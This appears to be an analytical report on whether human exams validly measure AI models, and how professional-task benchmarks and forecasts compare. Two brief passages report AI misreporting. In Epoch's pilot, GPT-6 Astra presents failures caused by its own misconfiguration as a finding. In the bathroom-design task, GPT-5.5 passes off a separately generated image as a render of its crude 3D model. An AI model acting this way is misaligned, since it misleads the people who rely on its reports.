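With a model, the mismatch could be much larger. Suppose the average candidate has a 40% chance of answering a question about a rare drug interaction and an 80% chance of reading an X-ray correctly. A model gets such questions right 99% and 60% of the time. In the simplest form of item response theory,

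log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty.

If we set the average candidate's ability at 0, the drug question has a difficulty of 0.4 and the X-ray question −1.4. The model's ability is then 5.0 based on the drug question, far above the average candidate's, and −1.0 based on the X-ray question, well below it. No single ability score describes the model's performance on both questions.

Models could break invariance in this way for several reasons. They learn from far more text than anyone can read, so a question that is hard for people because the fact is obscure may be easy for a model. A person's score on a long exam also partly reflects sleep, nerves and stamina, whereas a model that gets each question in a fresh prompt doesn't tire between the first and the last. Models also have a different mix of strengths from people. GPT-3, for example, beat undergraduates at number patterns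 but could not plan how to move gumballs between bowls.

The clearest failures so far come from personality questionnaires, which usually include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 between the two kinds of statement in people. In language models the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. A general habit of agreeing or disagreeing would produce this result whatever the model's "personality" was.

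*Position* (2025) uses evidence of this kind to argue that researchers should stop giving AI human tests and develop new ones. The case is strong for personality tests but weaker for exams, because a model can't get a medical question right just by tending to agree.

### Four Spanish exams

García-Hidalgo and colleagues compared which questions were difficult for people and for models in the January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Each question has four options, with 3 points for a right answer and a 1-point penalty for a wrong one, so blind guessing earns nothing on average. Removing annulled questions left 839.

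They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, along with Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Each took the exams once with a neutral prompt and once with an "expert" prompt, for 12 configurations in total. GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt did best, getting 795 questions right (94.8%). Haiku did worst, with 85.2%. The table compares the best configuration with the average candidate (leaving out blank answers).

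| Exam | GPT-5.2, high effort | Average candidate | Correlation in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.5% | 67.7% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 90.5% | 61.7% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 92.4% | 55.2% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 97.1% | 65.6% | 0.38 |

For the last column, the researchers ranked the questions by the share of candidates who answered them correctly, and again by the share of the 12 configurations that did. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. Over the 828 questions with complete data, the correlation was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45).

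That figure is hard to interpret on its own because all 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly. Those questions tie for easiest, and so many ties would lower the correlation even if models were just like very good candidates. The researchers therefore simulated that case 2,000 times, assuming that people and models share one scale of difficulty and giving the models a fixed advantage large enough to match their real average score. The expected correlation was 0.63, and no run produced one as low as 0.40.

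The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that most candidates would get wrong and every configuration would get right, but there were actually 147. Since the simulated models had the same average score as the real ones, the real models must have made more of their mistakes on questions that people find easier. They still did worst on the questions people found hardest, averaging 72% on the hardest tenth and 100% on the easiest.

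The gap between 0.40 and 0.63 probably overstates the difference between people and models. The simulation's formula treats mistakes by takers of equal ability as independent. But six of the 12 configurations were the same model, GPT-5.2, with different settings, and they presumably missed many of the same questions. Twelve takers who often make the same mistakes would produce more questions that all of them get right, and a lower correlation, even on a shared scale. García-Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that the configurations are related, but the size of the effect is hard to judge without a new simulation.

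When models got a question wrong, their answers looked quite similar to people's wrong answers. They picked the most popular human wrong answer 63.7% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options in the same proportions as people.

Missing pictures also made some questions harder for the models, for reasons unrelated to medicine. In nursing and pharmacy, the researchers ran the picture questions without the pictures, and the models got 71.2% of them right, compared with 95.1% of the others. In medicine, where the models received the pictures, they got 89.9% of the picture questions right and 96.6% of the others. Very few questions were affected, though, and the correlation was still only 0.49 in psychology, which had no pictures.

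The study has other limits. Each configuration ran only once, and the researchers had totals for each question but not each candidate's answers, so they couldn't formally test measurement invariance. They also didn't check for contamination. The study's funder, Healthcademia, runs a medical chatbot, which the researchers kept out of the main comparison. (It scored 80.4%.)

García-Hidalgo and colleagues consider only the first of Kane's four steps well supported for models. They call generalisation to other exams and prompts uncertain, and extrapolation to clinical work untested. Leading models' high scores on several kinds of new exam give some support to generalisation. Extrapolation is harder to support. A person who scored 94.8% on these papers would almost certainly know the basics, so an examiner wouldn't need to check, but someone does need to check whether a model knows them.

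### Do abilities go together in models?

When every test in a set correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. They can then calculate a general factor, the single dimension that accounts for most of the correlation between the tests. In people, this factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. A general factor is a statistical summary, and psychologists still disagree about whether it has a single cause in the brain.

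*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) looked for the same pattern in models. The final version uses scores downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and factual knowledge, and many of the questions came from MMLU.

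All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Both figures are higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest some undramatic reasons:

- The tests for models were long, with a median of 300 questions, and long tests give more reliable scores. On the six shortest tests the average correlation was 0.63.
- All the tests were in text. Between the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, the average correlation is 0.55 to 0.60.
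- Models don't have good and bad days in the way that people do.

If the tests were equally long and equally varied, the difference between models and people might be small.

So a version of the exam board's inference works for models. If one model beats another on a written test, it will probably beat it on other written tests too. But Ilić and Gignac did not test vision, short-term memory or speed, and a general factor is evidence only about the abilities measured by the tests it comes from.

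The scores also didn't divide up as a theory of human intelligence predicted. Ilić and Gignac sorted the 12 tests into four human abilities: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. A statistical model with those four groups gave impossible results, and the version that fitted the data had a general factor plus one group for reading and knowledge combined. This isn't strong evidence that language models differ from people, because reading and knowledge are also closely linked in people, and the reasoning tests were mostly arithmetic.

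Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence, in the sense of solving new kinds of problem, or achievement, meaning how much a model has learned in training. Their data can't distinguish between the two. Larger models tended to score higher on the factor (a correlation of 0.54), which is consistent with either interpretation.

### Why a shared upward trend inflates correlations

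Among children aged 5 to 15, height goes with vocabulary, because both increase with age. Release dates have a similar effect on models. Suppose that in any given year, being good at maths tells you nothing about how good a model is at essays. Models from 2023 average 40 points on both tests and models from 2025 average 80, with a standard deviation of 10 within each year. If we pool equal numbers from the two years, the standard deviation between the years is 20, and

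correlation = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 400 / 500 = 0.8.

That is a strong correlation between two abilities that are unrelated in any one year.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of the models had scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval (a programming test), and one dimension accounted for 90% of the variation in those scores. The share fell to 77% when he instead used how far each model scored above or below each test's trend for its release date.

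Time therefore explains some of the general factor, but not most of it. Time differences are less of a problem for Ilić and Gignac's result, because most of their models were released only a few months apart.

Krakauer also calculated the share separately for four periods, leaving out GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Share of variation on one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
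| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the drop from 92% to 64% in the share of variation that one dimension accounts for as a sign that models have begun to specialise, with reasoning models pulling ahead on hard mathematics and science. This is plausible, but the 64% figure comes from four models on four tests, and he says it can't be tested statistically. It could also be due to chance. When he randomly shuffled seven models' scores, one dimension still accounted for 64% or more of the variation about one time in 20, and with only four models that would happen more often.

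Saturation may also have lowered the last figure, because the remaining differences between models near the ceiling are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with anything.

The evidence for the decline before September 2024 is stronger. With GPQA Diamond included, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, each of which had seven models. Developers had not yet released the first reasoning models, so reasoning models can't have caused this decline.

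### What would a model's IQ be?

An IQ is a rank. The testers give the same set of tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of people of each age, and

IQ = 100 + 15z,

where z is how many standard deviations a person is above the average for their age. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people.

A model has no age group, so whoever tests it has to choose one to compare it with. They also have to decide what to do about timed tasks and tasks that involve arranging blocks. Leaving these out changes the test, and describing a picture in words may solve part of the problem for the model. Two testers who make different choices can get very different IQs for the same model, and no testing body has set a standard.

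Even with a standard, an overall IQ would be misleading for a model. It is useful for people because a person's scores on the different parts of the test tend to be fairly similar. A model might have a better vocabulary than anyone in the sample but fail to remember a shape, and the average of those two results would describe neither ability.

In a UCLA study, GPT-3 beat the average score of 40 undergraduates on a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices that uses digits instead of shapes. This is a fair comparison with those students, but it doesn't give GPT-3 an IQ, because no representative sample of people has taken the digit version and GPT-3 could score quite differently on the original shapes.

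Ilić and Gignac describe a stricter test that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He wanted experts on human intelligence to write a new set of IQ tests for machines. At the easier level, programmers could supply data and methods for the tasks. At the harder level, the computer would have to organise the information itself, as people do. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* points out that IQ tests are imperfect measures of human intelligence and that critics object to their biases, so even Detterman's test would only partly settle the matter.

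### Ten abilities instead of one number

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it proposes a profile of separate abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which comes from a century of human test results. The theory has general intelligence at the top, several broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones below those.

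Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities and give ten mental ones 10% each. They divide each ability into smaller parts with their own points. Reasoning, for example, includes 4% for induction (working out a rule from examples) and 1% for planning. The proposal describes what to test and gives sample tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can use it to assess a model by hand.

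| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

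GPT-5 got full marks on the two abilities that school exams test most. It scored zero on storing new memories, which was tested with tasks such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. On retrieval, it lost all the points for avoiding invented facts. No licensing exam would reveal the memory problem, because an exam board can assume that a doctor will remember the patients they saw that morning.

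Some scores are debatable. GPT-4 gets zero for vision on the grounds that it couldn't perceive images, but OpenAI gave pictures to a version of GPT-4 in its 2023 exam tests. The table is also dated, as the project's page still used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as its examples in August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, praises this one for fixing its list of abilities in advance, so a developer can't pass by choosing the tests that suit its model. But the definition doesn't specify whether showing an ability when prompted is enough, and it doesn't require abilities to carry over to new conditions.

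The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* calls the definition "very broken" and objects that it is built around human beings. That is true, but this is a definition of human-level AI, so some comparison with people is unavoidable. The objection is stronger against the choice of categories, because psychologists found the broad abilities by studying how people differ from one another, and models needn't differ in the same ways. Krakauer adds that many models now come with tools, and compares testing them without tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting that person write. A model that can save notes and search them later might deserve more than zero for memory.

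The total is the weakest part of the measure and much less informative than the ten separate scores. An average lets one ability make up for another, so a system with full marks on nine abilities and no lasting memory would score 90%, although it might be useless for any job that takes more than a day. GPT-5's total of 57% also doesn't mean that it was 57% of the way to human level in time or effort, because the remaining points may be harder to gain than the earlier ones. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

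### Prediction without a human trait

A test can still be useful even if it fails all these conditions. Exam scores can help an employer predict whether a model will write accurate discharge letters if models with higher scores write more accurate ones, whether or not they have medical knowledge in the human sense. Someone can check this by comparing models' scores with the accuracy of their letters.

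Human testing doesn't always meet the strict standard of measurement invariance either. *GYROval* describes an index of social values that researchers use to compare countries, although most of the index isn't invariant across them. The paper also describes checking a model's test answers against evidence from outside the test. Predicting what a model will do doesn't require invariance, but claims such as "this model is more knowledgeable than the average doctor" do, because they compare a trait across two groups.

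*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tested models with questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, varying the wording and the order of the options to see whether the answers were stable. It then gave the models related tasks to check whether their scores matched their behaviour. If the sexism questionnaire works, for example, a model that scores high on it should also use more sexist language when it writes reference letters.

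Such a check has to use models, because the evidence that exam scores predict a doctor's performance comes from doctors. It also has to compare models released at about the same time. Newer models have higher exam scores and probably write better letters, so the two would correlate across several years of models even if the exam were useless for choosing between this year's. Krakauer's adjustment for release dates would work here too. A relationship found in earlier models might not hold for reasoning models, whose training improved mathematics much more than essays, so someone would need to check it again.

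## Do models that pass professional exams do professional work as well?

Models that pass professional exams do not yet do professional work as well, except on some shorter tasks, though the gap is closing quickly. On written tasks that take a person an hour or two, models produce usable work most of the time. On longer projects, they still fail more often than they succeed. In late 2026, the best model fully completed 46% of the tasks in a test of professional workflows, and the best published result on a set of freelance projects was 16%. Models from the same year answered nearly every question correctly on a standard set of medical licensing questions.

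### What an exam leaves out

Examiners do much of the work before a candidate sees the question. They decide what the problem is, select the facts that matter and make sure that an answer exists. A bar exam question might be whether a tenant can recover her deposit. In a law office, the same tenant might spend half an hour complaining that her landlord is rude and mention the deposit only as she leaves. The lawyer has to notice that the deposit is the better claim, ask for the lease, find that two pages are missing and work out whether the case is worth the fee. The bar exam's performance tests come closest to this because they give candidates a file of documents, but even there the examiners supply everything a candidate needs.

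Exam questions are also short and mostly independent, so a mistake on one usually doesn't affect the others. In an audit, a wrong figure on the first day can spoil a week's work.

Errors also matter less in an exam. Candidates for the US medical licence typically pass with about 60% of the multiple-choice items right, and their wrong answers don't harm patients. Practising doctors have to answer for their mistakes, so part of their skill is recognising when they don't know enough. Most exams don't test this, and earlier models were bad at it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models mostly reported 80% to 100% confidence, however accurate they were. An exam score wouldn't show whether newer models are better at this.

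### Diagnosis in medicine

According to Margondai and colleagues, a Microsoft system that coordinates language models correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%.

The physicians' 20% accuracy understates how well they normally diagnose patients. The cases were unusually hard, and the physicians were generalists. The researchers didn't let them use a search engine or ask a colleague, which a generalist would do with a baffling patient. Microsoft was also testing its own product, and the paper had not been peer reviewed.

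The study supports the narrower claim that the system can name a rare disease far more often than an unaided generalist can. That would help a doctor who is stuck. But the study is weak evidence about ordinary appointments, where much of the difficulty is spotting the one serious case among dozens of harmless ones.

A hospital is also more likely to give a model to its doctors than to replace them with it, and doctors using a model don't always do as well as the model alone. Margondai and colleagues conclude from past experiments, including a 2024 analysis of 106 of them, that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments predate today's models, and many used simple classification programs, so the size of the effect may have changed, but its cause probably hasn't. A doctor who overrules the model when it is right, or trusts it when it is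 wrong, loses some of its advantage. A hospital therefore can't tell from a model's score how well its doctors would do with the model, and the score is an even weaker guide to how well patients would do with it at home.

### Work samples judged by professionals

In *GDPval*, OpenAI tried to test models on tasks closer to everyday work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task asks for a finished piece of work instead of an answer. Professionals then compared the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

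CoinGeek reports the first results, from September 2025, on 220 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47% of its comparisons with human work; graders preferred the human's work in the other 53%. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%.

Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that scores 50% is slightly worse than the experts. If 10% of comparisons are ties, a model exactly as good as the experts will win 45% of them and score 55%.

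The first results are now a year old and probably out of date. Performance had roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 models, according to Margondai and colleagues, who trust this trend more than the level. On that trend, the best models of 2026 have very probably passed 55%. But progress on this kind of work doesn't always follow progress on exams. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, runs its own adaptation of GDPval and rates models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. GPT-6 Astra, which had just solved nearly every problem in a set of research mathematics, was rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo formula,

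expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−45/400)) ≈ 0.56,

so the older model would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45. Perhaps Astra spent less effort on checking and revising, but the turn counts alone can't establish that.

A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. An accountant whose reports are better than a colleague's six times out of ten may still be unemployable if one of the other four contains a ruinous mistake.

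Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) tested models on a much larger set of shorter tasks. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's database of occupations and collected over 60,000 ratings of models' work from experienced workers. In mid-2024, models succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks that take people about an hour and a half. In 2025 the figure rose above 70%. The researchers included only tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so these rates don't describe whole jobs.

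### Freelance projects

For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 whole projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, 3D modelling, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An AI agent (a model that can use a computer over many steps) gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

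In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those six were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or about 1.2%. Many failures were basic. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted, empty or unusable files. Evaluators found 45.6% of deliverables to be of poor quality. The successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and simple data visualisation.

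Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which is less reassuring than it sounds. If two people each rejected 97% of the deliverables at random, they would agree

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94%

of the time. The high figure mainly reflects how easy most of the failures were to recognise. Mazeika and colleagues themselves expect agreement to fall as the work gets better.

Within eight months the best automation rate had risen to 15.8%, or 38 projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives this figure for Claude Fable 5, along with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, apparently from an earlier version of the results.)

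Some of that rise came from giving the agents more resources and feedback. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. The later agents could spend $50, or $150 in Fable 5's case, and had up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising. The organisers set the spending limits high enough that few projects would reach them, so Fable 5's larger allowance probably doesn't explain most of its lead over Opus 4.8. The comparison with 2025 is less exact because more of the setup changed.

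The work still fell visibly short of professional standards. In one project, the client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of diamond. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone looked carelessly made. The Center for AI Safety published three of Fable 5's deliverables as examples and says a client would not have accepted any of them as finished.

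The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so even a system that scored 100% might be poor at tutoring or managing a project.

### Professional workflows in 55 fields

In June 2026 researchers led by the University of California, Berkeley published an even broader test, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked specialists in 55 fields for projects they had already completed, which had often taken days or weeks. The test has 1,490 tasks, about a tenth of them public. A video-editing task, for example, might involve moving a running cheetah from one film into footage of a race.

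The agent works on a virtual computer with the relevant software installed. When it stops, a script usually compares its output with a hidden reference and gives a score from 0 to 1. Many tasks also have a condition that the work must meet to score above 0. For example, a cutting path for a machine part scores 0 if it would make the tool hit something, however good the rest of the path is.

The best result in the first round was 24.0% of tasks fully completed, by GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. Claude Fable 5 completed 22.0%. GPT-5.5's results varied a lot with difficulty:

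| Group of tasks | Number | Fully completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (easiest) | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum (all 55 fields) | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Sun explains that the team built the exam to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. The first results fit those predictions poorly, but they don't show how far agents were behind people, because the main results include no human experts attempting the same tasks. Someone completed each project originally, but a second specialist might fail the script's check by using a different, equally good method.

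Sun and colleagues classified the causes of failed tasks for one system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's own harness. In roughly three quarters of cases, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a bad approach. Agents often wrote a makeshift script instead of using the software that people in the field use. These failures reflect a lack of practical knowledge that few written exams cover.

Scores have since risen a lot. In November 2026 Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 45.9% of tasks fully completed, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 24.0%, because the new version has 122 public tasks and the first round had 152. In a cleaner comparison, on the new version and in the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 37 of the 122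 tasks and its GPT-6 Astra completed 52.

These tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not. The order at the top also means little, since Gemini leads Opus 5.5 by three tasks.

### Law and finance

*APEX-Agents* (2026) tests agents on long tasks created by corporate lawyers, investment banking analysts and management consultants. The tasks require an agent to work across several files and programs. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score in January 2026, succeeding on 24.0% of tasks with one attempt at each, almost three years after GPT-4 passed the bar exam.

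Snorkel AI, which supplies data to AI developers and helps fund the Berkeley test, publishes several newer ones. These were the best scores on its site in November 2026:

| Test | Kind of work | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnorkelLegal | Legal workflows | Gemini 4 Argon | 46.0% |
| SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | Insurance decisions | Grok 4.7 | 30.5% |
| SnorkelFinance 2.0 | Financial analysis and compliance | Grok 4.6 | 25.1% |
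| MBABench 2.0 | Financial models in spreadsheets | GPT-6 Astra | 15.8% |

Snorkel AI lists no human scores for comparison, and it has a commercial reason to publish tests that models fail. Still, the low scores are consistent with *APEX-Agents*, which comes from a different company. Legal work appears to be easier for models than financial modelling, perhaps because more of it is reading and writing, but the best model still failed more than half of the legal tasks. A law firm would have to check such work, and the totals don't show whether a task failed because of a missing date or an invented precedent.

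The Berkeley test adds very little evidence about law. Only two of its 122 public tasks are legal, and one of those is to calculate fees from a billing record.

### Why the scores disagree

Depending on the test, the best models succeed on 16%, 46% or more than 70% of professional tasks. The tests differ in several ways at once:

| Test | Human time per task | Who or what grades | What counts as success | Best result here |
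|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study | About 1½ hours | Experienced workers | Usable without edits | Above 70% (2025) |
| GDPval | Hours to days | Professionals, blind | At least as good as an expert's work | 47% (2025) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Hours to weeks | Mostly scripts | Full marks | 45.9% (2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 11½ hours (median) | Three trained evaluators | A client would accept it | 15.8% (2026) |

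Task length is the obvious explanation, and a good one for some work. Margondai and colleagues cite results from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when given two hours per problem, but only half as high when given 32 hours. METR's time horizon, a measure of AI progress, is also based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for models.

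But task length can't explain the table, since some Berkeley tasks took specialists weeks and models still do better there than on freelance projects. Within the Remote Labor Index, models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a trained musician can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some artwork or code that would take a person hours. The kind of work seems to matter more than how long it takes, at least across such a varied collection.

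The tests also differ in how much information they supply. OpenAI found that giving models more context improved their results on GDPval. In the Remote Labor Index, the brief comes from the freelancer who did the job, and the organisers made sure it contained enough to finish the project. Real clients often leave things out. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained for even a very high score to show that a model could do a whole job. If so, the low scores on these tests are more likely to overstate than understate how well models would do professional work.

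Grading may be the largest difference between exams and professional work. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of 79 benchmarks, says that anyone grading an agent has to choose which result to inspect, which properties to judge and how to reach a verdict. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) adds that benchmarks stop at different stages of a job. One test of a customer-service agent might end when the agent finds the right refund rule, and another when the customer receives the money.

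In the MIT study, the models' success rate depended heavily on the standard used. According to Fortune (2026), which covered an earlier version, workers rated each result from 1 to 9, where 7 meant "minimally sufficient" and 9 meant "superior". In late 2025, about 65% of results reached a 7, but the chance of a 9 was never above 50%, whatever the length of the task. A company that needs only an acceptable first draft could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that sells excellent reports.

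It also matters who grades. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For example, one task asked GPT-5.5 to build a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce a realistic picture from it. GPT-5.5 submitted a crude model and a good-looking picture that it had made separately with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's agents are weak at using 3D software.

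### When one mistake spoils the work

Each right answer on an exam earns marks even if others are wrong, but much professional work is usable only if all of it is right. If a report has to meet 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with probability p, the share of reports with no faults is p²⁰.

| Requirements met, on average | Reports with no faults |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
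| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that scores 95% by the exam method would produce a flawless report only about a third of the time. The table also shows that small gains near the top matter, since going from 95% to 99% more than doubles the number of reports that need no correction.

Mistakes cluster on hard tasks rather than occurring independently, so the share of flawless work is higher than this formula predicts. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4% on the Berkeley test, which under the formula would mean almost no perfect results, yet it fully completed 45.9% of the tasks. An exam score resembles the 77.4% average, but an employer who wants to stop checking the work needs to know the much lower share of tasks completed fully.

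Epoch AI found an even wider gap when it tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, which someone who read only its summary could easily have believed.

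Work that needs correction can still save time if fixing it is quicker than starting from scratch, so full-pass rates understate how useful models are as assistants. Claims about speed and cost tend to overstate the benefit. Margondai and colleagues point out that the popular claim that models do GDPval tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper counts only the cost of running the model, and leaves out the time people spend explaining the task and checking the result.

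### Which gaps have narrowed

Three tests have both early and later results, though two of the comparisons are rough. Agents' Last Exam used a different set of tasks the second time, and the later agents on the Remote Labor Index had better working conditions. The last column gives the gain in log-odds.

| Test | Early best score | Latest best score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (mid-2026) | 2.0 |
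| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% (June 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) | 1.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 48.6% (July 2026) | 69% (September 2026) | 0.9 |

AutomationBench-AA has 657 office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Artificial Analysis (2026) scores the share of objectives that a model achieves without breaking any of the business's rules. GPT-6 Astra took the lead with a score 20 points higher than that of Claude Fable 5, which had led about two months earlier.

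The Remote Labor Index has the lowest score of the three but the largest gain in log-odds. That gain is the least certain, because it starts from only six successes. The current level may also be higher than 15.8%, because Scale AI's full ranking, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has Fable 5 at the top but no result for Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

Progress has been slower where every detail has to be right. On a test of reasoning about professional documents, Astra met all the criteria in 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for Sol. By the end of 2025, the best model score on RE-Bench was slightly higher than the human experts', but that doesn't show which would score higher with 32 hours per problem.

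Across thousands of short tasks, Mertens and colleagues found steady improvement and little sign of sudden jumps. Progress on a single task can still feel sudden, because a model's output is only worth using unchecked once it is good enough almost every time. Epoch AI has seen this happen once so far, with basic chart-making. It dropped that task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the average down, so the 65% that Hong and colleagues report slightly understates how much of Epoch's work models can do.

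## How far do test scores support forecasts of human-level cognitive work?

Test scores are good evidence of what scores will be in the next year or two, but much weaker evidence of when AI will do cognitive work as well as people. Forecasters who agree about future scores can still differ by decades on when AI will reach that level, because they disagree about how much of cognitive work the tests leave out.

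The argument from tests to forecasts has three premises:

1. Scores will keep rising as they have.
2. The tests sample the abilities that work needs.
3. Whatever the tests omit will improve at a similar pace.

If all three premises are true, a forecaster can extend the trend to the level of a skilled worker and estimate when models will reach it. Most forecasters rely on the last premise, often without stating it, because real tests omit a lot of what a job involves.

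### Will scores keep rising?

Recent forecasts that assumed steady progress have tended to be too cautious. In early 2026, the best model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, predicted how far this task length would rise by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours. A month later she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by which time Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours.

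Another group used data up to April 2026 to predict how well models would do without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes on the same kind of scale by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra, released in September 2026, at roughly 15 to 40 minutes.

METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If better models speed up work on their successors, scores could rise faster than past trends imply.

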